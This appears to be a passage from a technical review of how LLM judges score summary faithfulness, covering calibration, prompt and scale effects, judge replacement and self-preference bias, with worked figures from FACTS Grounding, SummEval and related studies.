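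Category thresholds can reveal a problem that agreement statistics miss. On a working scale, each step up should require more of the quality being measured than the last. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the LLMs' ratings alone, the thresholds for the question about violence were out of order. The LLMs still agreed well on that question, with an alpha of 0.758, even though the points on the scale did not work as distinct levels. Cong and colleagues' fitting procedure forces the thresholds into the right order, so it could not detect this problem in SummEval.

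The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally severe with every piece of work, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as potentially unrealistic. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this assumption on four sets of English essays. On two sets, all 11 LLM judges became harsher relative to a human rater as the essays got better. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth mostly showed the opposite. When a judge's severity changes with essay quality, adding a constant to its scores can't fully correct them.

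### What the model finds in SummEval

Cong and colleagues fitted the model once to the eight human raters and once to their 17 LLM judges, and found a correlation of 0.37 between the two sets of quality estimates. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they compared only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters and only the three experts. Most of the increase came from leaving out the crowd workers, since the larger judges reached only 0.41 against all eight human raters. These correlations are for overall quality, not faithfulness, because the model gives each summary a single $q$ for all four criteria.

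The result for consistency is more relevant to faithfulness. About 75% of summaries were hard for the LLM panel to rate on consistency, compared with 51% for the human panel. A summary counts as hard on a criterion if the average absolute difference between a panel's ratings and the fitted model's predictions is above that panel's median across all four criteria. On coherence, fewer summaries were hard for the LLM panel (34.8%) than for the human panel (57.3%).

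Because each panel has its own median, about half of its cases are hard by construction. The 75% therefore shows that the LLMs' ratings fit the model worse for consistency than for the other criteria, not that the LLMs made more mistakes than people did. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking claims against a source is particularly difficult for LLM judges, which is plausible. Part of the misfit could also come from the model itself, which has no term for a summary that is good on one criterion and bad on another, such as the faithful but garbled palace guard summary. To explain the gap between LLMs and people, such summaries would have to cause more misfit for the LLMs. The gap widened slightly, to 26 points, when only the experts and the larger judges were included.

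The two panels also differed in which cases were hard. Across all 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, the correlation between their hardness values was only 0.145. A judge's agreement with people on overall quality is therefore a poor predictor of where its individual ratings will be erratic.

### Why correlation does not justify a threshold

Many uses of an absolute score depend on a fixed threshold, such as publishing any summary that gets at least a 4. The case against validating such a rule by correlation alone is short:

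1. A fixed threshold needs a stable meaning. A 4 has to stand for about the same level of faithfulness whenever someone applies the rule.
2. Correlation does not establish that meaning. Adding a point to every score leaves both ordinary and rank correlation unchanged, and rank correlation survives any change that keeps the scores in order.
3. A high correlation with human ratings therefore does not justify the threshold.

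The second premise is a mathematical fact, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much judges differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's study they differed greatly. Twelve LLMs marked 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, although Sonnet's correlation was slightly higher. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the severe judges. The human scores came from online correction platforms and contain errors, but random errors in them would not explain why two judges' averages differ by 219 points on the same essays.

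*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, provides a real version of the two-judge example. Six LLM judges graded the same answers from 12 systems. The other five judges' rankings of the systems correlated with the main judge's ranking at 0.92 to 0.97. But at a fixed pass mark of 50 out of 100, the average pass rate ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. Neither study is about summaries, but the same arithmetic would apply to faithfulness scores.

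The errors can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a paper on safety scoring, warns that a judge can rank cases correctly but rate the severe ones too mildly. Its smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" to 44% of the cases that the largest judge rated "critical" or "high".

A threshold can work without calibration, which is one objection to the first premise. If a user knows that judge B scores one point too low, they can set its threshold at 3 and get the same decisions as with judge A. But they could not work out the 3 from a correlation. They would need human labels for a sample of summaries, and the relation between scores and labels would have to hold for later summaries. It may not hold even with the same judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) compared thresholds chosen on the coding attempts being judged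 with thresholds chosen on separate attempts. With the separate attempts, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes did not change for a Gemini judge but fell by 45.7% for a Claude judge and 62.5% for an OpenAI judge. Replacing the judge model can also change the relation between scores and labels.

### When ranking is enough

Finding out which of two summarizers is more faithful may not need a calibrated judge. If the judge scores both one point too low, the difference between their averages is still right. The BenGER and GPBam results support this, since their judges differed in severity but mostly agreed on the order of the systems. Sunkavalli also found no reliable evidence that correcting for severity changed which LLM judges agreed best with people, although the test could only have detected large changes.

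For individual summaries, the reply holds whenever the judge puts them in the right order, but the right order is not enough for comparing averages. Suppose one summarizer's outputs deserve two 3s, and another's deserve a 2 and a 5. The second has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. A judge that gives a 4 to every summary that deserves a 3, and is otherwise correct, still ranks the four summaries perfectly. But it gives the first summarizer an average of 4 and the second 3.5, which reverses their order. If the judge had been off by the same amount in the same direction on every summary, the summarizers would have stayed in the right order.

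The judge must also be equally severe with both systems. If it is half a point more lenient with one of them, it can reverse a true difference of 0.3 points, and scoring more summaries will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same statistical correction to two models can also reverse their ranking when the judge's error rates differ between them.

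Judges do treat systems differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLMs judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two of the 36 pairs differently from the voters, while GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. Three of the five judges favored systems from their own provider more than the voters did, and Luna strongly favored Anthropic's. The votes recorded general preferences, so these biases may differ in size when judges assess faithfulness. But the judges chose between two answers without scoring either, so a ranking can be wrong even when there are no absolute scores to calibrate.

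## How the prompt and the scale change the score

Changing a judge's instructions can change its results greatly, even when the judge model and the texts stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which language models respond to requests about a document using only what the document contains. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, and the requests include questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries. An LLM judge gives each response an all-or-nothing verdict, passing it only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A judge's average score is therefore a pass rate.

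### Two prompts for the same judge

When Google updated the benchmark in 2025, it tested candidate judges on 320 responses with human labels. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared the prompt from the benchmark's first version (v1) with a "slightly modified" one (v2). They report precision and recall, from which the pass rates follow. Recall is the share of faithful responses that the judge passes, and precision is the share of passed responses that are faithful. The published figures fit 252 faithful and 68 unfaithful responses, so the human pass rate is 79%. For GPT-5, the arithmetic is:

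| | Prompt v1 | Prompt v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 92.86% | 72.62% |
| Faithful responses passed | 0.9286 × 252 = 234 | 0.7262 × 252 = 183 |
| Precision | 82.69% | 89.27% |
| All responses passed | 234 / 0.8269 = 283 | 183 / 0.8927 = 205 |
| Pass rate | 283 / 320 = 88% | 205 / 320 = 64% |

GPT-5 is about 10 points more lenient than the human labels with prompt v1 and about 15 points stricter with v2. The totals for the two prompts differ by 78 responses out of 320, which is very unlikely to result from random variation between runs alone.

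The same change of prompt had different effects on other judges:

| Judge | Pass rate with v1 | Pass rate with v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 94% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient while the other two judges became stricter. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an edit tested on one judge will affect another in the same way, even within one model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% with v2, but the size of its fall from v1 is unclear because the paper lists two different v1 results, which work out at 82% and 95%.

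### Seven templates in the first validation

The first version of the benchmark tested a wider range of prompts on judges from 2024. Those models are now out of date, but few experiments have varied the instructions so much with everything else fixed. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, gave three judges seven templates:

- Whole response: the judge thinks step by step and calls the response accurate or inaccurate.
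- Sentence by sentence: the judge labels each sentence in turn, then gives a final answer, which has to be "inaccurate" if any sentence is.
- Span by span: a separate prompt for each short stretch of the response asks whether it is accurate and where the evidence is.
- Quoted evidence: the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, gives a reason, and quotes the relevant passage. The template tells it to be very strict and to use no world knowledge unless it is trivial.
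- Quoted evidence, alternative wording: the task is nearly the same, but the template does not demand strictness.
- Double-check: after the quoted-evidence step, a new prompt shows the judge one sentence with the passage it quoted, and asks only whether the passage entails the sentence.
- SimpleQA: this template takes its name from a benchmark of short factual questions.

A judge using the quoted-evidence template should label the first sentence of the bridge summary "supported" and the second "contradictory", quoting "will take six months", so the summary fails.

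Jacovi and colleagues report how many faithful responses each judge failed and how many unfaithful ones it passed, as percentages. The percentages fit 344 faithful and 62 unfaithful responses, 406 in all, although the paper states N=402. With the double-check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 48.84% of the faithful responses, or 168, and so passed 176. It also passed 25.81% of the unfaithful ones, or 16. Its pass rate was therefore (176 + 16) / 406, or 47%. With the SimpleQA template it passed 339 faithful and 55 unfaithful responses, or 97%. The same calculation gives the other pass rates:

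| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Whole response | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentence by sentence | 82% | 97% | 95% |
| Span by span | 69% | 88% | 86% |
| Quoted evidence, alternative | 66% | 92% | 83% |
| Quoted evidence | 60% | 89% | 75% |
| Double-check | 47% | 72% | 54% |

The human figure is 85%. Each judge can land well above it or well below it, depending on the template.

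Closer checking finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. Claude passed 45 of the 62 unfaithful responses when it judged the whole response at once, and only 13 when it went span by span. However, going span by span also increased the number of faithful responses it failed from 23 to 77. One false alarm is enough to fail a response, so longer responses are more likely to fail wrongly, just as they are more likely to contain real errors. The double-check can add false alarms because it doesn't show the judge the rest of the document, so a correct sentence can fail if the judge quoted too little in the previous step.

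Comparing the two quoted-evidence templates comes closest to testing the effect of wording alone. All three judges had pass rates 3 to 8 points lower with the strict template than with the other. The templates also differ in a few details, such as whether the judge must quote the nearest passage for an unsupported sentence, so the demand for strictness may not explain the whole difference.

### Why the best macro-F1 can give the wrong pass rate

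Google chose its prompts by macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class of responses, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the faithful and the unfaithful class. Let $TP$ and $TN$ be the numbers of faithful responses that pass and unfaithful responses that fail, which are the correct verdicts. Let $FP$ be the number of false passes, $FN$ the number of false failures, and $N$ the number of responses. Then

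$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FP + FN}\right)$$

$$\text{judge's pass rate} - \text{human pass rate} = \frac{FP - FN}{N}$$

False passes and false failures can cancel out in the pass rate, but both lower macro-F1. GPT-5 makes 49 false passes and 18 false failures with v1, and 22 and 69 with v2. Although v2 produces more errors in total and a pass rate further from the human one, its macro-F1 is higher (65.2 against 61.8). This is because unfaithful responses are scarce, but macro-F1 gives them as a class the same weight as the faithful ones. GPT-5 catches 46 of the 68 unfaithful responses with v2 and only 19 with v1, which outweighs the extra false failures.

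Macro-F1 can also stay nearly the same when the pass rate changes a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a macro-F1 of 64.9 with v1 and 64.1 with v2, but its pass rates differ by 10 points. Google selected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with v2, and the benchmark averages the two. On the validation responses, their average pass rate is 70%, 9 points below the human figure.

GPT-4o shows the same conflict in the first validation. The quoted-evidence template had its highest macro-F1, 69.7, and a pass rate of 75%. The span-by-span template had a macro-F1 of only 63.1, but its pass rate of 86% almost exactly matched the human rate because its 40 false passes and 35 false failures nearly canceled out.

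A matching pass rate is not enough to validate a judge. A judge that passed 252 of the 320 responses at random would match the human pass rate exactly but be useless for finding errors. The choice of prompt therefore depends on the purpose. With GPT-5 as the judge, v2 is better for catching unfaithful responses, but v1 gives a closer estimate of the share of responses that are faithful, unless the evaluator corrects v2's pass rate for its known errors.

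### Longer and shorter scales

A judge that scored consistently across scales would give the same summary 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100. To test this, Li and colleagues had their six LLM judges score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They allowed fractions so that the shorter scales did not force the judges to round. They then rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the absolute agreement (ICC) between each judge's scores on the three scales. The ICC averaged 0.95 for toxicity ratings. On SummEval it was 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.60 for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023.

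The twelve graduate students also used all three scales, on 150 items from six benchmarks, 25 of them from SummEval. Sessions with different scales were about a week or more apart. The table compares the students' average scores with the judges' average scores:

| Scale | ICC, all items | ICC, SummEval | Average gap on SummEval, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 10.0% |
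| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 12.0% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 9.7% |

Li and colleagues recommend a scale of 0 to 5, but on SummEval its lead over 0 to 100 is tiny for a sample of 25 summaries, and the average gap is slightly smaller on 0 to 100. The case against 0 to 10 is stronger. That scale had the lowest ICC on five of the six benchmarks, and it did worse than 0 to 5 for both judges that Li and colleagues retested at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. But it had the highest ICC on the remaining benchmark, which consists of chatbot answers, so no scale suits every task.

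Choosing a scale for SummEval by how well the LLM judges agreed with each other would have led to the wrong choice. The six judges agreed with each other most on the 0-to-10 scale, where they agreed least with the students.

These results concern summary quality in general, because the judges' prompt asked about relevance, coherence and fluency as well as consistency, and the students gave one score for overall quality. But one of the largest disagreements involved a factual error. A football report said that Bayern Munich's manager, Pep Guardiola, had a hole in his trousers, and the summary said it was Porto's manager. The students' average score was 1.69 out of 5, and the judges' was 4.10. Li and colleagues found that disagreements on all three scales tended to involve a single specific detail like this, so a different range would probably not have helped.

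A longer scale adds resolution only if the judge uses the extra levels. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that LLM judges of summaries did not follow the scale when the prompt asked for finer scores. If a judge used only multiples of ten on a scale from 0 to 100, for example, it would have 11 levels instead of 101. Prompts often include little guidance on the scores between the endpoints. The judge prompt in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) gives the lowest and highest permitted scores but doesn't describe any level.

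### Reversing the numbers and reordering the list

The numbers on a scale are only labels for descriptions, so swapping them should not change the verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, and keeping the criteria the same. A reversed score $s$ converts back to $6 - s$, so a summary that got a 4 on the normal scale should get a 2 on the reversed one. Because judges don't always repeat their scores, they also ran the normal prompt twice and used the agreement between the two runs as a baseline.

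On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when given the normal prompt again, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. This drop of 17 percentage points is therefore mostly an effect of the numbering. Across the seven judges, the drop ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B to 25 for GPT-4o mini.

Six of the seven judges had their smallest drop on consistency, the criterion that measures faithfulness, and for three of them the drop was under 2 points, which Kim and colleagues treat as negligible. They tentatively suggest that this is because a judge can check consistency against the source but has to set its own standard for coherence or relevance. The exception was GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, which had its largest drop on consistency, at 9 points. The measure counts only how often scores change, not whether they rise or fall,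 so it doesn't show the effect on an average or a pass rate.

The order in which the prompt lists the scores also affects which one the judge chooses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question and tests ten orderings of a five-point rubric, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (28%) than the last (17%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

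*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the score levels from best to worst, or labeling them with letters or Roman numerals. But judges are biased toward different positions in the list, so a fixed order that reduces the bias of one may increase that of another. Changing the number of levels isn't a reliable fix either. For five of the six judges Xu and colleagues tested, position bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine.

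When a prompt asks for several scores at once, as many do, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated SummEval's four criteria through the prompt and found that position had a statistically significant effect for every judge and every criterion. In the most extreme case, the average score Qwen3.5-9B gave on one criterion varied by 0.8 points out of 5 depending on the criterion's position. Adding a fluency question above the faithfulness question may therefore change the faithfulness scores even if the faithfulness rubric stays the same.

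Averaging over several orderings reduces the problem. Random orderings worked about as well as the balanced set. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orderings improved correlation with human ratings about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. When Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed order with the balanced average, the summary chosen as the best of four changed in 26% to 41% of the SummEval comparisons. Some of these changes probably occurred because averaging broke ties.

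Kim and colleagues also averaged normal and reversed scores. On SummEval, this brought six of the seven judges slightly closer to the human ranking. However, for the four judges on which they were compared, averaging two runs of the normal prompt did about as well, so most of the benefit probably came from having two scores instead of one.

### Examples and reasoning

Worked examples can make a judge less sensitive to the layout of the rubric. Xu and colleagues compared how strongly judges preferred particular positions in the rubric under several prompts. Adding two examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced this preference by about a third. A step-by-step check reduced it by 8%, and an instruction to ignore the order reduced it by 1%. Rewriting the list as continuous prose increased the preference by 21%.

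But examples don't necessarily correct how strictly a judge scores. Donati, Savino and Torroni (2025), in *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, gave 24 models a rubric describing every level and 15 examples spread evenly over the scale. The models rated 50 summaries of Italian news articles, which GPT-4o wrote to vary in quality. Nearly all the models scored higher than the human expert on nearly all the criteria, especially fluency and coherence. The examples were balanced, so a skew towards high scores in them can't explain this. But there was only one expert, whose strictness could account for part of the gap.

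A language model writes its answer in order, so a judge's explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. To test the effect of reasoning, researchers use pairs of prompts like those in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which both ask for a rating from 1 to 9 and are identical except that one asks for a short explanation first.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when the prompt told them to give a verdict without an explanation. On the harder of its two test sets, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, but DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models stayed stable or improved slightly. These judges were comparing answers, so the results are only weak evidence of how asking for an explanation changes an absolute score.

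Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict doesn't make it strict. The whole-response template in the first FACTS validation included an instruction to think step by step, and GPT-4o still passed 58 of the 62 unfaithful responses. More reasoning doesn't reliably remove a judge's preference for certain positions either. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on a set of stories, the preference fell sharply from low to medium effort and then rose a little at high effort.

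### When detailed instructions change little

Other experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt hardly matters. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave LLM judges increasingly detailed prompts on eight datasets, including SummEval. The shortest asked for the quality of the text from 1 to 5. The next added the name of a criterion, such as coherence, and the longest also defined the criterion and described every score. They measured the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings:

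| | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, all datasets | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 8B, all datasets | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium, all datasets | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| All judges, SummEval | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo the full rubric worked barely better than giving it only the name of the criterion. The full rubric helped the small Llama model and made Phi-3 worse. On SummEval, perplexity did better than the full rubric, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.408. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and it needs no instructions. Familiar wording may well go with good ratings for fluency and coherence, which are part of SummEval, but an unfaithful summary can also consist entirely of familiar wording.

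*Evaluating the Evaluator* used models from 2024, but newer models show a similar pattern in mathematics. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B judge solutions to research-level problems with three templates, which asked for a score from 1 to 10, a score from 0 to 7, or only whether the solution was correct. The score levels differed, partly because the templates used different scales, but the order of the solutions hardly changed, with rank correlations between templates above 0.9 when scores were averaged over 64 runs per solution.

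Both results are compatible with the large shifts in the FACTS tables, because a prompt can make a judge uniformly stricter without changing its correlation with human ratings.

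## How a new judge model changes the score

Replacing the judge model can change scores as much as rewriting its prompt. FACTS Grounding provides two kinds of evidence. Its first version used three judges side by side, and its second version replaced all three.

### Three judges, the same responses

Jacovi and colleagues collected responses from nine systems to the benchmark's 860 public prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged every response, each with the template that had done best for it in validation. The table shows the percentage of responses that each judge passed:

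| System | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.4 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 88.7 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 72.7 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.8 | 67.2 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.8 | 62.1 | 71.4 |
| o1-mini | 70.8 | 50.2 | 63.1 |
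| o1-preview | 69.2 | 50.1 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o was the strictest judge for every system, and Gemini was the most lenient. Their scores for the same o1-mini responses differed by more than 20 points. Gemini judged most of the responses faithful, while GPT-4o judged only half of them faithful.

The ranking changed much less. The rankings by Gemini and GPT-4o differed only in the order of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had a rank correlation of 0.98. Claude's ranking had correlations of 0.82 with Gemini's and 0.85 with GPT-4o's, mainly because it placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first instead of fourth. The same three OpenAI models were at the bottom of all three rankings.

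The judges also disagreed about how far apart the systems were. Gemini 1.5 Flash led o1-mini by 20.6 points with Gemini as the judge and by 31.8 with GPT-4o. Subtracting a constant from Gemini's scores would therefore not turn them into GPT-4o's. The judges' error rates explain much of this. In validation, Gemini failed 5.2% of the faithful responses and 43.5% of the unfaithful ones, while GPT-4o failed 17.2% and 67.7%. If a share $u$ of a system's responses is unfaithful, and these error rates hold for every system, the expected failure rates are

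$$\text{Gemini: } 0.052 + 0.383u \qquad \text{GPT-4o: } 0.172 + 0.505u$$

The constants differ because GPT-4o raises more false alarms. The slopes differ because GPT-4o is better at separating unfaithful responses from faithful ones, so the systems' scores are further apart. Two systems whose values of $u$ differ by 0.5 would score 19 points apart with Gemini as the judge and 25 with GPT-4o.

### Judges that favor their own models

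With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the model itself came first in one ranking but fourth on the benchmark's 859 private prompts, so its first place may not reflect favoritism. Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own responses 3.23 points higher on average, but they don't explain how they calculated this.

The published scores allow a rough check of whether each judge favors its own responses. The check takes the difference between a judge's score for its own responses and the other two judges' average for them, then compares it with the same difference for the other eight systems. By this measure, Gemini gives itself no advantage on either set of prompts. GPT-4o gives itself an advantage of 1.9 points on the public set and 6.0 on the private one, and Claude gives itself 5.3 and 0.6. The average across the three judges and both sets is 2.3 points, but the figures for GPT-4o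 and Claude change so much between the sets that none of them is reliable on its own.

The difficulty is that a judge may score its own output highly because the output is good, or because the judge scores everything highly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate these explanations with a regression. In slightly simplified notation, the rating that judge $j$ gives an answer is

$$\text{rating} = a_j + \beta_j h + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

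$h$ is the average human rating of the answer, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge's score follows it. The constant $a_j$ captures the judge's general severity, and $\eta_d$ allows for differences between criteria. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers and $\lambda_j$ is the bonus it gives to other models from the same provider. In one of their simulated examples, $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer that people rate 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.4 if another model did.

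Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts, 200 of which asked for summaries of news articles. Each model then rated all 5,364 answers, and three people also rated each answer. The study found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and that GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not favor other models from their families.

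Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their human ratings would predict, and the gap was larger for faithfulness than for other criteria. Mistral Large favored itself more on faithfulness than on other criteria. Most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions, which is mildly reassuring for judging summaries. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest, but could not test, that the models may have learned from older summarization datasets to prefer other writers' summaries.

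The faithfulness estimates depend on human ratings, and the low alpha shows that raters agreed little on which answers were worse. When $h$ is a noisy measure of quality, the regression can't fully adjust for it, and part of a real difference in quality between models can show up as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from LLMs of other families and got similar results overall, so noise in the human ratings is probably not the main cause of the measured bias. But LLM judges may share errors that this check would miss.

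A self-preference bonus of a few points is much smaller than the 20-point difference in severity between Gemini and GPT-4o, but it matters when systems have similar scores. The average ratings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated.

### New judges for the same benchmark

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues introduced version 2 of FACTS Grounding. The prompts for the systems stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three original judges, and the judge prompt changed as well. Google DeepMind had listed scores from the old leaderboard in June 2025, in a table comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with its competitors. Three systems appear in both places:

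| System | Old judges | New judges | Fall | Failure rate, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 74.2 | 13.6 | 12.2% → 25.8% |
| o3 | 69.6 | 36.2 | 33.4 | 30.4% → 63.8% |
| o4-mini | 62.1 | 29.3 | 32.8 | 37.9% → 70.7% |

The ranking stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over o3 grew from 18 to 38 points. All three failure rates roughly doubled, so they changed more evenly than the scores. With only three systems, that evenness could be a coincidence.

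The published margins of error do not account for such changes. Cheng and colleagues report o3's score as 36.2 ± 2.2, a 95% confidence interval that reflects the limited number of prompts but not the uncertainty from the choice of judges.

The new judges may not have caused the whole fall. Google may have collected new responses from the systems, and the June figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from a preview version. The judges also decide whether a response is eligible, meaning that it answers the request well enough. An ineligible response fails even if it is faithful. In version 1, a response was ineligible only if all three judges agreed, and this rule lowered scores by at most 5 points. The new judges also took over this task and may have disqualified more responses.

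The validation results suggest that something besides general strictness was involved. Among responses with human labels, GPT-5 failed 68% of the unfaithful ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 49%, an average of 58%. At those rates, even a system whose responses were all unfaithful would have a failure rate of only 58%, but o3's was 64% and o4-mini's was 71%. Either the judges disqualified many responses as ineligible, or the errors in these systems' responses were easier to catch, for example because each response contained several. In either case, error rates from the validation set would be a poor guide to these two systems.

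In the December 2025 results for newer systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0). Claude Opus 4.5 follows at 62.1. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, therefore rank second and third on their own scores. A preference for models from the judges' own families can't explain the whole ranking, because GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0 and GPT-4.1 only 45.6. The published scores are averages of the two judges, so we can't tell from them how much each judge favored itself.

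### Origin, order and resolution

A replacement judge can differ from its predecessor in three ways, according to Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They write the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to a text $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

The list $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of the text on separate criteria. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, and $w_v^\top z(x)$ is the weighted sum. The constant $b_v$ makes the judge more lenient or more severe. The function $g_v$ converts the result into a point on the scale, and a higher input never gives a lower score.

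If only $b_v$ changes, the origin of the scale moves. The scores of all texts shift in the same direction and keep their order, so a correction fitted on a sample of texts can convert old scores into new ones.

If a new judge weights types of error differently, it can rank summaries in a different order. Suppose one summary contains the wrong duration for the bridge repair, and another has the right duration but adds two unsupported claims about the bridge's history. A judge that takes off one point per error gives them 4 and 3 out of 5. A new version that takes off two points for a contradiction and half a point for an unsupported claim gives them 3 and 4. No correction that preserves the order of the old scores can convert them into the new ones.

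If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives almost every text the same score, which no correction can undo.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges on 348 research proposals, not summaries. The proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions whose human reviewers had rated their soundness. Each pair of judges received the same prompt, so only the model changed. The table gives the results for the proposals outside a small set that Zhang and Yang kept for checking the judges:

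| Old judge → new judge | Shift in average, in standard deviations | Agreement on order (Kendall's τ) | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33, more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11, stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45, more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Kendall's τ is a rank correlation like Spearman's, but calculated from pairs of texts. In these results, newer judges are not always stricter, contrary to a common assumption.

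Zhang and Yang class the Qwen update as mainly a change of origin. The new version gave higher scores to weak, middling and strong proposals alike. But a third of the top 30% changed, partly because the judge's output is somewhat random, and some of the top 30% also changed when they ran the same version twice. Updating Qwen added only 12 percentage points to this run-to-run change, compared with 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

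Gemma is the paper's example of a change of order. Its average score hardly moved, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift includes zero. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter with the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient with the strongest third, which the average alone would not show.

After its update, Mistral distinguished less between proposals, giving 93% of them the same score, although its written explanations still discussed the particular proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so the failure was in turning the assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. On 48 pieces of code, the same update made the judge more lenient, but it still separated good code from bad. A judge that works on one kind of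 text may therefore fail on another, and these results don't predict how the three updates would affect faithfulness scores.

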